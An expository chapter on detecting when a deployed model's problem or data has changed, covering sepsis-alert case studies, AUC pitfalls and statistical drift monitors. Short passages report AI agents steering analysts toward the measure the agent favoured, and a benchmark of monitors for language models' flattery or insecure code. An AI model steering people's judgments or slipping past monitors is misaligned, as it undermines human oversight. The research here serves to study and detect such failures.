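In statistics, an error of the first kind is finding an effect that isn't there, and an error of the second kind is missing one that is. Kimball (1957), in *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, added a third, "the error committed by giving the right answer to the wrong problem". He blamed poor communication. A researcher may leave out details to save the statistician's time, and the statistician may not ask for them.

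In one of his examples, an engineer brought a statistician a list of particle sizes and said his method couldn't detect particles smaller than 0.7. He wanted to estimate the average size and the spread from this incomplete sample. The statistician was busy and handed him a paper on incomplete samples. But the engineer had let particles settle in a liquid, and each size on the list was a cut-off determined by how long he had waited, not the size of a sampled particle. He had measured the percentage of particles above each cut-off, which calls for a different method. He discovered the mistake only because one of his results fell far outside a table in the paper.

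In another example, a researcher phoned a friend to ask how to compare two correlations. The friend recommended a standard method, but it was wrong for these two because they came from the same observations and shared a variable. He found this out by chance when they met at a seminar.

Kimball thought that preparation, patience and persistent questioning would prevent most such errors. His evidence is a handful of cases, mostly from his own experience, and he admitted that nobody knew how often the error occurred. *Deconstructing Statistical Questions* places more of the blame on statisticians who replace a researcher's question with a mathematically easier one.

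Kimball's consultants had the wrong problem from the start. People can make the same error just by continuing to use an existing system, if the problem changes while the system keeps solving the old one.

### Four ways a problem changes

The kinds of cases a system receives can change. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) lists changes that can disrupt medical AI systems. One example, which its supplement expands, is the "Angelina Jolie effect". After publicity about the actress, more people referred themselves for genetic testing for breast cancer. Such patients may have few or no symptoms. A model built to rank patients whom doctors had already found worrying would now be ranking people who came for a different reason, even if their forms looked the same.

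A measured target can also stop reflecting what people care about. According to the supplement, when American health officials introduced new billing codes for sepsis, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold, effectively overnight, and the recorded death rate fell. Illness doesn't change that fast, so hospitals were probably recording more cases, including milder ones. For a model that predicts the code, this is a concept shift, because similar patients now get different labels. Developers could refit the model to the new codes, but someone would still have to decide whether those codes identify the patients the hospital wants to treat early.

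Sometimes people's wishes change while the measurement stays the same. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) describes a "performative target shift", in which using a system changes the preferences by which people judge it. The paper suggests, without testing the idea, that widespread use of AI may make people more willing to let AI act for itself. Similarly, after a few years of quick repairs, the water company's customers may no longer put up with the one wrong part in ten that the company used to accept.

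The third kind of change is a new use for the output, as when the water company's managers began to rank jobs by the named part. Similarly, a hospital might take a score that prompts nurses to check patients for sepsis and start using it to decide who gets an intensive-care bed. The patients most likely to develop sepsis aren't necessarily those who would benefit most from intensive care.

Finally, the available actions or resources can change. Xerox's engineers no longer needed a program to diagnose disk faults once technicians could swap the circuit board. By contrast, the water company would need more information if it lost half its fitters. It couldn't visit every faulty pump, so it would need to know which faults could wait, and it couldn't work that out from the name of the part.

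| What changes | Question for the judge | Evidence that would help answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The kind of case | Would the people who defined the problem have recognised this case as one of theirs? | A merger, a new service or a new disease; staff who enter odd cases under the nearest heading |
| What the target stands for | If the system predicted its target perfectly, would people have what they need? | Complaints that continue while scores are good; new rules for billing or recording |
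| The use of the output | What did you do after you last read an output, and who else sees it? | Talks with users; forms, reports or meetings that have begun to cite the output |
| Actions and resources | Could someone act on a right answer today, and would it be the best use of their time? | Staff who mute or ignore alerts; cuts in staffing; new treatments, tools or spare parts |

Policy changes are the easiest of these to follow, because organisations usually write them down and date them, but their effects can still be surprising. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* gives the example of a sepsis model that has learned to treat a doctor's order for a lactate test as a sign of danger. If the hospital tells doctors to order the test more often, an order becomes a much weaker sign. A judge who reads the new policy in advance can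 ask which systems depend on the practice it changes.

Workarounds are harder to interpret. A nurse who mutes an alert may think it is wrong, or right but too late, or right but useless because no doctor is free. Counting muted alerts can't separate these reasons, so the judge has to keep asking questions, as Kimball recommended. A dispatcher who is asked whether the pump adviser is accurate may truthfully say yes, but the judge is more likely to hear about the managers' list of jobs if she asks what the dispatcher did with its last answer.

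### Too many sepsis alerts

Epic Systems, an American medical records software company, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of sepsis. At the University of Michigan's hospital, a score of 6 triggered an alert on the wards. In April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital paused the alerts. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals* reports that nurses had said the alerts were rising to levels that "felt untenable".

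In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) examined whether the number of alerts had really risen. They collected the model's scores from four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020 and lined up the hospitals by the week of the first COVID-19 case. They applied the same threshold of 6 everywhere and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

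Three weeks before the first case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients on an average day, of whom 953, or 9 percent, set off an alert. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients, 35 percent fewer, but 1,363 of them, or 21 percent, set off an alert. Daily alerts had risen by 43 percent, and two weeks later there were 1,504 a day. The share of patients with alerts generally rose at larger hospitals but varied more at smaller ones.

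The share rose partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of their healthier patients were gone. But if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the number of alerts would have stayed at 953 a day, or 14 percent of the remaining patients. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from sicker patients, from the model wrongly flagging new patients, or from both.

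Four months earlier, Finlayson and colleagues had called the alerts "spurious" and blamed dataset shift, their term for distribution shift, because COVID-19 had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Wong and colleagues were more cautious, even though Karandeep Singh, who headed the Michigan committee that oversees such systems, was an author of both papers. They allowed that dataset shift could explain the rise, but noted that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when resources are short. Many of the alerts may have been for patients in real danger, since more than a quarter of hospital patients in the first wave died or needed a transfer to intensive care.

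A simple rule shows why a nurse would have trouble telling these explanations apart. An alert is worth answering if

*p* × *B* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the alert is right, *B* is the benefit of catching a case early, and *C* is the value of what the nurse would otherwise do with the time. Suppose that one alert in eight is right, *B* is 12 and *C* is 1. Answering an alert then brings an expected benefit of 1.5 at a cost of 1. If dataset shift halves *p*, the benefit falls to 0.75 and the alert is no longer worth answering. If *p* stays the same but the ward fills with patients on ventilators and the nurse's time becomes twice as valuable, the benefit is still 1.5 but the cost is 2. In both cases the nurse has too many alerts that aren't worth the trouble. But the first is a failure of reliability, while in the second the model is as reliable as before and the problem has changed.

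*B* may have fallen too. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals had designed many of their responses to sepsis alerts with bacterial infections in mind, so those responses may not have suited COVID-19 patients even when the alerts were accurate.

Doctors could have told these explanations apart by reviewing a sample of alerts from before and after the first case. A fall in the share of alerts that were correct would have pointed to dataset shift. If the share had held steady, the hospital would have needed to ask nurses what other work they were neglecting in order to answer the alerts, and whether the standard response was helping. The study didn't measure accuracy, so its results can't show which explanation was right or how much each contributed.

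Michigan didn't need to know which of the three explanations was right before it paused the alerts, since each was a reason to pause them. The answer would matter more when the hospital decided how to bring them back. If the model is wrong about patients, it needs refitting. If the nurses are overstretched, the hospital can raise the threshold or send alerts to a separate team. If the response is wrong for the disease, doctors need a new one.

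Someone judging a model can't infer that it has failed just because a new disease has arrived. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024), Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues tested their own models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury on records from two German hospitals up to 2021. They found no surge in alerts during the pandemic, and the models ranked patients about as well as before. The predicted probabilities of sepsis and delirium drifted away from the actual rates, but this had no detectable effect on how useful the models were for decisions. These models were different from Michigan's and were tested on past records, so the result doesn't show that Michigan's nurses were wrong.

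### The second version and the meaning of a good score

Epic released a second version of the model in 2022, and by August 2025 it was running in 731 hospitals. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version did better at every site, though how good it is depends on what a hospital wants from it.

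Researchers usually grade such models by the area under the curve, or AUC, the ranking measure that Andonov and colleagues used for the Munich models, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. If *s*₁ is the score of a randomly chosen case in which sepsis follows and *s*₀ the score of one in which it doesn't, then

AUC = P(*s*₁ > *s*₀) + ½ P(*s*₁ = *s*₀)

The formula does not define a "case". A case could be a patient's whole hospital stay or a single score at one moment, and the choice can change the result greatly.

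Three hypothetical patients are in their third hour in hospital, and their scores stay constant. Patient A has a score of 40 and will develop sepsis tomorrow. Patient B has a score of 20 and will develop it in five hours. Patient C has a score of 10 and won't develop it. If each patient counts as one case, A and B are the positive cases. Both outrank C, so the AUC is 1. If the question is instead who will develop sepsis within the next eight hours, only B is a positive case. B outranks C but not A, so the AUC is 0.5. The same scores can therefore make the model look perfect or no better than chance, depending on which patients count as positive cases.

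Tuttle, Maas and colleagues made this comparison with real patients in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). They used 31,951 hospitalisations, 1,049 of them with sepsis, at three Boston-area hospitals in 2024. The model was running during these stays, but staff couldn't see its scores. For the per-patient result, the researchers took each patient's highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began, or from the whole stay if the patient didn't have sepsis. For the per-prediction result, at every hour of each stay they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight.

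The AUC was 0.86 when calculated per patient and 0.62 per prediction. Tuttle and colleagues argue that the per-patient method overstates the model's performance. The researcher can pick the right eight hours only by knowing when sepsis began, which no doctor knows beforehand. The method also leaves out false alarms earlier in the stays of patients who later developed sepsis. Patients without sepsis typically stayed for less than five hours, compared with almost a week for those with it, so they had less time to set off a false alarm.

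Many hospitals mute a patient's alerts for a while after each one, so that staff aren't overloaded. When the researchers simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC dropped to 0.53, hardly better than guessing. They think early false alarms had muted later alerts that mattered.

The table compares these results with those from the four health systems. Tuttle and colleagues set the alert threshold at 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation, while Wong and colleagues set each site's threshold to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases.

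| Study | What counts as a case | AUC | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuttle and colleagues | A patient's stay | 0.86 | 14.5 percent |
| Tuttle and colleagues | A prediction for the next 8 hours | 0.62 | 4 percent |
| Wong and colleagues (2026) | A patient's stay | 0.82 to 0.92 | 13 to 26 percent |
| Wong and colleagues (2026) | A prediction for the next 4 hours | 0.75 to 0.86 | 2 to 4 percent |

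The AUC fell much less in the four health systems. Unlike the Boston hospitals, all four had first adjusted the model to their own patients. The two teams also calculated the per-prediction result differently, so 0.62 doesn't represent the model's performance in general. But the share of correct alerts dropped steeply in both studies.

Suppose a hospital will accept ten false alerts for each true one. In Boston the model produced about six false alerts per correctly flagged patient, which is within the limit, but about 24 per correct prediction, which is far above it. The first figure is closer to what the hospital needs if it wants a list of patients to watch during their stay, but it should use the second if it wants to send a nurse to the bedside now. If a hospital began with a watch list and later turned it into bedside alerts, it would be using the output for a new purpose, and its old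 evaluation would no longer apply.

The result also depends on the definition of sepsis, and none is simply the true one because each serves a different purpose. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) scored the second version against three official definitions on the same 198,494 hospital visits. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition that American hospitals use to report quality of care, 0.89 under the one common in research, and 0.85 under the one that public health officials use to track the disease. But the model scored best under the research definition on a measure that gives more weight to avoiding false alarms. Developers had trained the model on that definition, and it also counted the most patients as having sepsis, which makes an alert more likely to be correct.

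### What reaches the judge

Michigan's nurses had a way to complain, and the committee that received their complaint could suspend the alerts. Finlayson and colleagues want every hospital to make reporting easy and to tell clinicians that it has noted their concerns and, where appropriate, acted on them. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a rubric for outside assessors that includes whether the people affected can comment on the problem formulation throughout a system's life, not only during design.

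Even a good reporting channel picks up unnecessary alerts better than missed cases. A nurse notices every unnecessary alert but isn't told when one is missing. At the threshold Tuttle and colleagues used, the model would have given no warning in the eight hours before 38 percent of sepsis cases. Patients a model misses may not know that it scored them. A judge therefore can't rely on complaints alone and has to look for people the system missed.

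Slow change produces fewer complaints, because people get used to it. *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability* (2026) gives an illustrative case of a public agency whose officers use a score to help them decide cases. Officers override the score less often, because agreeing is faster and their supervisors now treat it as standard practice. People appeal less often, because they have fewer other ways to present evidence. The agency also moves staff away from careful review. Accuracy may even improve, and nobody breaks a written rule. The paper cites work that documents similar changes in real agencies.

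Fewer overrides could also mean the score has improved. To find out, the agency could ask officers to decide a sample of cases before seeing the score, then compare their decisions with those of colleagues who saw it. The agency could also reread the problem definition in its assumption register on a fixed date each year, whether or not anyone has complained.

People may also have reasons not to see that a problem has changed. Schön describes professionals who ignore facts that don't fit their methods, or who blame "personality" or "politics" when their advice fails. Some use labels such as "problem tenant" to get rid of clients who resist their help. He warns that this protects the professional's confidence at the client's expense. At the water company, a head of maintenance who has just reported that nine names in ten are right may not welcome the news that managers needed something else.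 A supplier could lose a contract if its customer redefined the problem.

People can be biased in this way even when they act in good faith. *Problem Defining and the Consulting Process* points out that specialists tend to see a problem in terms of their own field, so an industrial engineer may see an inefficient flow of materials where other consultants see something else. The water company could reduce this risk by asking a dispatcher, a fitter and a customer to describe the problem separately, before any of them hears the maintenance department's version.

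AI systems now also influence how people define problems. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which researchers randomly assigned expert analysts' AI agents to favour one outcome measure or another. Ninety-two percent of the analysts chose the measure their agent favoured. If someone checking the system asks such an analyst whether its target is still right, the analyst may simply repeat the agent's preference.

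Yet language models can also help with the problem check. When Zhang and Coston gave the newer models no hint, 80 percent of the child-welfare responses still included a warning that past interventions had affected the recorded outcomes, though most of the code in those unprompted responses ignored this. An analyst who read only the code, or checked only the finished model's accuracy, could easily miss the warning.

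## What statistical monitoring can and cannot show

The problem check depends mostly on talking to people, but software can do much of the measuring for the reliability check. It can compare new inputs with older ones as soon as the new ones arrive. Counting errors takes longer because someone has to supply the labels. A fitter may not open a pump until a week after the adviser named a part, and in some fields nobody ever learns the right answer.

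### Comparing new inputs with old ones

The simplest monitor is a range check, like the one in Compton and colleagues' program, which flags any value outside the recorded limits. It is good at catching broken sensors, such as a gauge showing an intake pressure of 40 bar, but it misses a drought that lowers most pressures without pushing them past the limits.

A two-sample test compares a batch of recent inputs with a batch of old ones and calculates how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if nothing had changed. One standard version, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares the share of readings at or below each value in the two batches and takes the largest gap. For example, if 30 percent of 1,000 old intake pressures were at or below 0.9 bar, but 55 percent of last month's 80 are, the largest gap is at least 25 percentage points. With batches of this size, chance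 alone produces a gap above about 16 points only one time in 20, so the test reports a change.

If the company runs this test separately on all five of the adviser's readings, the chance of at least one false alarm can reach 25 percent. The company can compensate by making each test stricter. Separate tests also miss changes in how readings combine. To catch those, engineers can train a second program to tell old cases from new ones. If that program does better than guessing on cases held back from its training, the inputs have changed. Detecting changes is harder with images or text, where each input contains thousands of numbers. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that classical two-sample tests can lose power on such data.

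A two-sample test detects differences in the inputs, but these may be harmless. If easy faults become more common, the adviser makes fewer errors, but the test still detects a change. With large enough batches, it will also detect differences too small to matter.

### Counting errors

Once labels arrive, the company can track the error rate itself. A control chart plots the rate each week against a limit, usually three standard deviations above normal. Suppose a refitted pump adviser is normally wrong on 5 percent of faults, and fitters report 20 findings a week. The standard deviation is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 20), or 4.9 percentage points. The limit is therefore 19.6 percent, so four errors in a week set off an alarm. If the true rate rises to 8 percent, the chance of four or more errors is 7 percent a week, and the alarm takes an average of 14 weeks to go off. If the rate stays at 5 percent,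 the chart gives a false alarm about once in 63 weeks.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, accumulates weak evidence from week to week. Its score starts at 0 and never falls below it. Each wrong answer adds 0.47 and each right answer subtracts 0.03. These amounts are logarithms of how much more likely each result is at an error rate of 8 percent than at 5 percent, so the designer has to choose both rates in advance. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) argues that such charts make strong assumptions about the data before and after a change, although people usually don't know what the change will look like.

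No chart can avoid the cost of waiting for labels. If the normal error rate is *p*₀ and the company wants to detect a rise to *p*₁, the number of labelled cases it needs for a single test is about

*n* = [ *z*α √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*β √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) ]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

Here *z*α is 1.645 for a one-sided false-alarm rate of 5 percent, and *z*β is 0.842 for an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise. For a rise from 5 to 8 percent, this gives (0.3585 + 0.2283)² / 0.0009, or about 383 cases. At 20 findings a week, collecting that many takes about 19 weeks, during which the adviser makes 11 or 12 more errors than usual.

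Smaller changes take much longer to detect. A rise from 5 to 6.5 percent would take about 1,424 findings, or 16 months, to detect. If the original adviser's error jumped from 6 to 30 percent in a drought, 14 findings would be enough, which is less than a week's work. But if labels take a year to arrive, as they do for a model that predicts next year's medical costs, detection takes a year longer in every case.

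### A running score against "nothing has changed"

The calculation above assumes the company tests once. If it runs a fresh test every week with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93 percent. Sequential tests avoid this problem by keeping one running score that people can check as often as they like.

A conformal test martingale is a sequential test that works like a gambler betting that something has changed. It doesn't require anyone to specify the error rates before and after. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, describe a version called the Simple Jumper. For the pump adviser, it would work as follows:

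1. Give each new case a conformity score, which is low if the case is unusual. This could be the probability that the adviser gave to the part the fitter then found to be at fault.
2. Find the share of all scores so far that are lower than the new one, breaking ties at random. This is the case's p-value. If the new score is third lowest out of 100, the p-value is between 0.02 and 0.03.
3. At the start, divide an imaginary capital of 1 equally among three accounts. One bets on low p-values, one bets on high p-values, and one doesn't bet.
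4. Before each bet, take 1 percent of the money in every account and share it out equally among the three, so that no account runs dry.
5. If the new p-value is *p*, multiply the account that bets on low values by 1.5 − *p* and the one that bets on high values by 0.5 + *p*.
6. Add up the accounts. Raise an alarm if the total has reached 100, and otherwise go on to the next case.

The test assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them was equally likely. If so, p-values fall evenly between 0 and 1, and the bets neither gain nor lose on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then gives

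P(capital ever reaches *c*) ≤ 1/*c*

With a threshold of 100, the test has at most a 1 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm. If the adviser starts to fail, low p-values become common, and about 15 in a row at 0.03 would raise the capital from 1 to 100.

Vovk and colleagues tried this on models that predict wine quality. They trained the models on white wines, ran the test on more white wines, and then switched to red. With a neural network, the median alarm came at the 55th red wine. With another type of model and a less suitable score, it came at the 720th, and at least a quarter of the runs had no alarm within the 1,000 red wines. One reason for the late and missing alarms is that red wines join the comparison group as they arrive, so they gradually stop looking unusual.

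The capital also tends to shrink while nothing changes, so after a few quiet years the test may need many strange cases just to bring it back to 1. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure avoids this by dividing the current capital by its value at each earlier moment and adding up the results. Its guarantee is weaker, since false alarms will happen, but on average at least *c* cases pass before one does. With *c* at 1,000 and 20 findings a week, that average is at least 50 weeks. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) proves that existing detectors of this kind are not the best possible and gives examples where they react very late.

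The exchangeability assumption also needs care if a system keeps learning while in use, because its scores can change even when the world hasn't. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines this case, in which the scores used to test the system come from the system itself.

A conformal test can miss a large change in the data. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Conformal Blindness*, simulated pairs of numbers, with one number predicting the other. When both averages moved from 0 to 2, the test's capital, which measures the evidence of a change, passed 10²⁵⁵. When they moved to 20 and 10 instead, the new data formed a separate cluster, but the capital didn't grow at all. Missing the change did no harm here, because the relation between the two numbers was intact and the predictions were as good as before. But Hallberg Szabadváry warns that an attacker who knew the scoring rule might be able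 to design a change that evades the test.

### Telling harmful shift from harmless shift

People monitoring a system want alerts about changes that make it worse, and preferably only those. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) runs two conformal tests side by side. One uses only the inputs. When it detects a change, the program estimates how much more common each kind of input has become and gives similar old cases more weight. The other uses labels to check whether the model's errors still match those on the reweighted old cases, and the two results together suggest a cause.

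| | Input test quiet | Input test raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Label test quiet** | No sign of change | A mild change in the inputs, for which reweighting is enough |
| **Label test raises an alarm** | Probably concept shift | Inputs too different for reweighting to work |

Prinster and colleagues created a change in the inputs in medical spending records that made the model's prediction ranges more dependable. An ordinary conformal test raised an alarm anyway, but the reweighted one didn't. When they created concept shift in three datasets, the reweighted test needed 116 to 190 labelled cases on average to raise an alarm. An earlier method that tracked errors directly, with a comparable guarantee against false alarms, needed 537 to 803. The advantage was smaller when the guarantee allowed occasional false alarms, and it disappeared on one dataset.

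The bottom-right cell of the table needs careful interpretation. In a drought, low intake pressures become more common and also mean something different. Both tests would raise an alarm, and the company might conclude that the adviser had only received too many unusual readings. Someone would have to look at the reservoir to discover that the meaning of the readings had changed too.

Other researchers try to detect harm without labels for the new cases. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) studies models pre-trained on millions of artificial tables, which then make predictions for a new table without further training. Its monitor briefly retrains the output layer to stay right on some old labelled cases while contradicting the model's earlier answers on the new batch. If the new cases resemble the old ones, these goals conflict and the model does worse on the old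 cases. If the new cases are very different, the model can achieve both, so an unusually small drop in performance on the old cases sets off the alarm.

Across 14 datasets, Nguyen and colleagues' method did as well as or better than 15 other methods at detecting harmful shift, and it gave fewer false alarms on harmless shift than most. But they chose a setting for their main comparison using examples of the shifts to be detected, and a company wouldn't have those examples. Their proof that the method works covers only severe shift, and the condition it depends on didn't hold on any of the ten datasets where they checked it.

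### How many alarms are real

Even a good monitor gives mostly false alarms if harmful shift is rare. Suppose harmful shift occurs in 1 percent of weeks, and a monitor catches 90 percent of these shifts but also raises an alarm in 5 percent of normal weeks. In 1,000 weeks, it raises 9 alarms in the 10 harmful weeks and about 50 in the 990 normal ones. The share of alarms that are real is

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.154

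or about 15 percent. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 percent would raise this to 48 percent, if the monitor still caught as many shifts. The company could also wait for a second monitor to agree. If the second had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, 77 percent of joint alarms would be real. Two monitors that use the same readings are unlikely to be independent, though, so a sample of fresh labels is a better second opinion.

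Only about one in 940 weeks without an alarm contains a harmful shift. But the 90 percent catch rate is an average over different kinds of shift. A monitor may miss every shift that doesn't change the readings, even if it catches nearly all the others.

### Two worlds with the same readings

No design can fix this last weakness in a monitor that receives only inputs. Two hypothetical versions of the water company, A and B, show why. A is the company before it bought ceramic bearings. Of every 1,000 faults in A, 200 occur in pumps that vibrate with a cool bearing. The adviser blames the impeller for all 200 and is right about 190 of them. Its overall error rate is 6 percent. In B, a supplier has changed its materials, so impellers rarely wear out and worn bearings stay cool. All the readings occur exactly as often as in A, but the bearing is now to blame for 190 of the 200 faults. The adviser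 still blames the impeller, which adds 180 errors and raises its overall error rate to 24 percent.

Let *X* be all the readings a monitor receives. A monitor is a rule that turns *X* into either an alarm or silence, perhaps with the help of random numbers. Since *X* has the same distribution in both worlds,

P(alarm in A) = P(alarm in B)

If the company tunes the monitor to raise an alarm at most 5 percent of the time in world A, where all is well, the monitor will also raise one at most 5 percent of the time in world B. More readings don't help, because the equation holds for any number of them. The old labelled records don't help either, because they are the same in both worlds. The adviser's answers, its confidence and a second model's output also don't help if the programs compute them from the same readings.

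Statistical monitoring cannot reliably estimate the error rate either. An estimate close to the true rate of 6 percent in A will also be close to 6 percent in B, where the true rate is 24 percent. An estimate of 15 percent would be wrong by nine percentage points in both.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that no method can estimate accuracy without labels for every kind of shift between old and new cases. Even someone who knew everything about the old cases, including their labels, and everything about the new inputs could work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new cases only if some assumption about the shift determined P(*y* | *x*), how likely each answer is to be right for each input. Anyone who knew P(*y* | *x*) could also build the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy without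 labels is as hard as solving the original problem.

Either of two common assumptions restores a guarantee. The first, covariate shift, is that the right answer for each input stays the same. One can then reweight the old errors by how much more or less common each input has become, provided that all the new inputs are of kinds that occurred before. The second, label shift, is that each fault still produces the same readings. One can then work out from the new readings how common each fault now is, and reweight the old errors to match.

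The choice of assumption matters because both assumptions can fit the same data. In the earlier example of the bad batch of seals, the adviser used to answer "seal" for 180 of every 1,000 faults and was wrong in 20 of those cases. It answered "impeller" for the other 820 and was wrong in 40. After the batch arrives, it answers "seal" 49 percent of the time. Suppose the company doesn't know about the batch, and the readings show only two patterns, one for each answer.

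If the company assumes covariate shift, each answer is as trustworthy as it used to be, and the estimated error is

0.49 × 20/180 + 0.51 × 40/820 = 0.079

or about 8 percent. If it assumes label shift, it can work out that 60 percent of faults are now seals, which gives the true figure of 13 percent. The company's limit is 10 percent, so the adviser is inside its envelope on one assumption and outside it on the other. The readings can't settle which is right, but a stores manager who knows about the bad batch probably can.

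Unlabelled data from a new period can fail to improve a model. Guo and colleagues adapted intensive-care models using up to 1,500 unlabelled cases from 2017 to 2019. The adapted models did about as well as models trained only on earlier years. For some tasks, models trained on labelled cases from the new period did clearly better.

### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector checks one input at a time and estimates whether it comes from a different source than the training data. Most detectors rely on the model they are meant to protect. Some measure how far an input is from the training cases in the model's internal features, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Others use the model's uncertainty about its answer.

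Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither measurement addresses the question. A model learns only the features that help it separate the classes it knows. The researchers trained a model to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The model had never needed to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped almost entirely. A detector that measured distance scored 0.537 on a ranking measure where guessing scores 0.5.

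A model's uncertainty does not always show whether an input is unfamiliar. The model may be unsure what to call a photograph of several objects, even though the photograph comes from the same source as the training data, and may give a confident answer for an unfamiliar striped texture. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models with detectors set to accept 95 percent of familiar images. The detectors based on uncertainty also accepted more than 60 percent of unfamiliar images on average.

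The usual remedies have problems. One is to train several models and treat disagreement between their predictions as a warning, but with more training data the predictions come to agree, even on strange inputs. Another is to train a model to give low-confidence predictions on a collection of odd images. This improved detection on most of the benchmarks, but it cut accuracy by more than 10 percent on altered versions of familiar images, such as noisy ones. Adding an "anything else" class helped only when the odd training examples resembled the odd cases that came later.

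Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, share much of this concern. They prove that disagreement among *M* models can add at most log *M* to a standard measure of uncertainty, so a slightly strange input and a very strange one may get similar scores. They propose modelling how likely the input is, as well as how likely each answer is given the input. In their experiment this made it much easier to identify the cases to reject, but they used the true likelihood of each input, which nobody has in practice. They accept that estimating it for images or text remains very hard.

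Li and colleagues had already objected to relying on the likelihood of the input. Whether *x* comes from a new source depends on the ratio

P(*x* | new source) / P(*x* | old source)

and a model of the old data supplies only the bottom half. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that this half is enough if unfamiliar inputs are spread uniformly. The two results are consistent, since the top half is then a constant. What remains in dispute is whether real surprises are anything like uniform. Droughts and new bearings aren't, because each affects particular readings in a particular way.

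Some apparent failures come from faulty tests. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) found that a detector scored 0.326, well below guessing, at spotting "unfamiliar" office memos, but the model had trained on memos. When Balachandran removed them from the training data, the score rose to 0.911. On 19 corrected tests, however, a program trained with labelled examples of the unfamiliar class still did better than any detector that lacked them, much as Li and colleagues would predict.

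Larger models may make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, found that detectors improved as the underlying vision and language models grew, and that the choice of detector mattered less. One detector scored 0.943 on a pair of similar image collections that had been hard to separate. Results were less encouraging on a harder test, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), where the best detector for models trained with labels accepted 64.4 percent of unfamiliar images when set to accept 95 percent of familiar ones, even though it used a very large recent model.

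A warning from one of these detectors is therefore a good reason to look at a case, but the lack of a warning is poor evidence that the case is familiar. The model may also answer an unfamiliar case correctly. Li and colleagues point out that people often want a model to handle a noisy image or a scan from another hospital, and that flagging every such input would defeat that purpose.

### A model's own confidence

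Many models give a probability with each answer. A model is calibrated if answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. The water company could use these probabilities to choose which faults a fitter should diagnose without the adviser, even if the probabilities are a poor guide to whether an input is new.

Garg and colleagues also use confidence to estimate a model's overall error. Their method picks a confidence level so that the share of old cases below it equals the old error rate. If the adviser was wrong on 6 percent of old faults, and 6 percent of all old faults had a confidence below 0.55, the level is 0.55. If 14 percent of this month's faults fall below 0.55, the estimated error is 14 percent. On a wide range of image and text benchmarks, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. They are immediate and cost almost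 nothing, so they are worth having while the company waits for labels.

They would fail in world B, where the estimate would stay at 6 percent because the adviser receives the same readings as in A and is exactly as confident. Garg and colleagues also note that models calibrated on old data are seldom calibrated on data from a new source.

The adviser's confidence also depends on its list of possible answers. If it can name only parts, its probabilities for the parts add up to 100 percent even when every part is sound and the problem is air in the pipe. It may give the impeller a much higher probability than the seal, but that doesn't help the dispatcher when neither is at fault.

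Low confidence is also ambiguous. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) found that when models were trained on data with some wrong labels, their low-confidence mistakes on familiar images had scores much like those of unfamiliar images. A monthly rise in low-confidence answers could therefore mean that new kinds of fault have appeared, or just that faults that were always difficult were more common that month.

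Users can prompt a language model to give its confidence in words or as a number. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tests this as a way to catch unfamiliar kinds of bad behaviour in other models, such as flattery or insecure code. A general-purpose model that rated the behaviour missed many cases. But combining its ratings of its own uncertainty with the scores of a guard model, a model trained to spot harmful output, improved detection. This supports using stated confidence as one signal among several.

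### Questions for a person, and questions that have to wait

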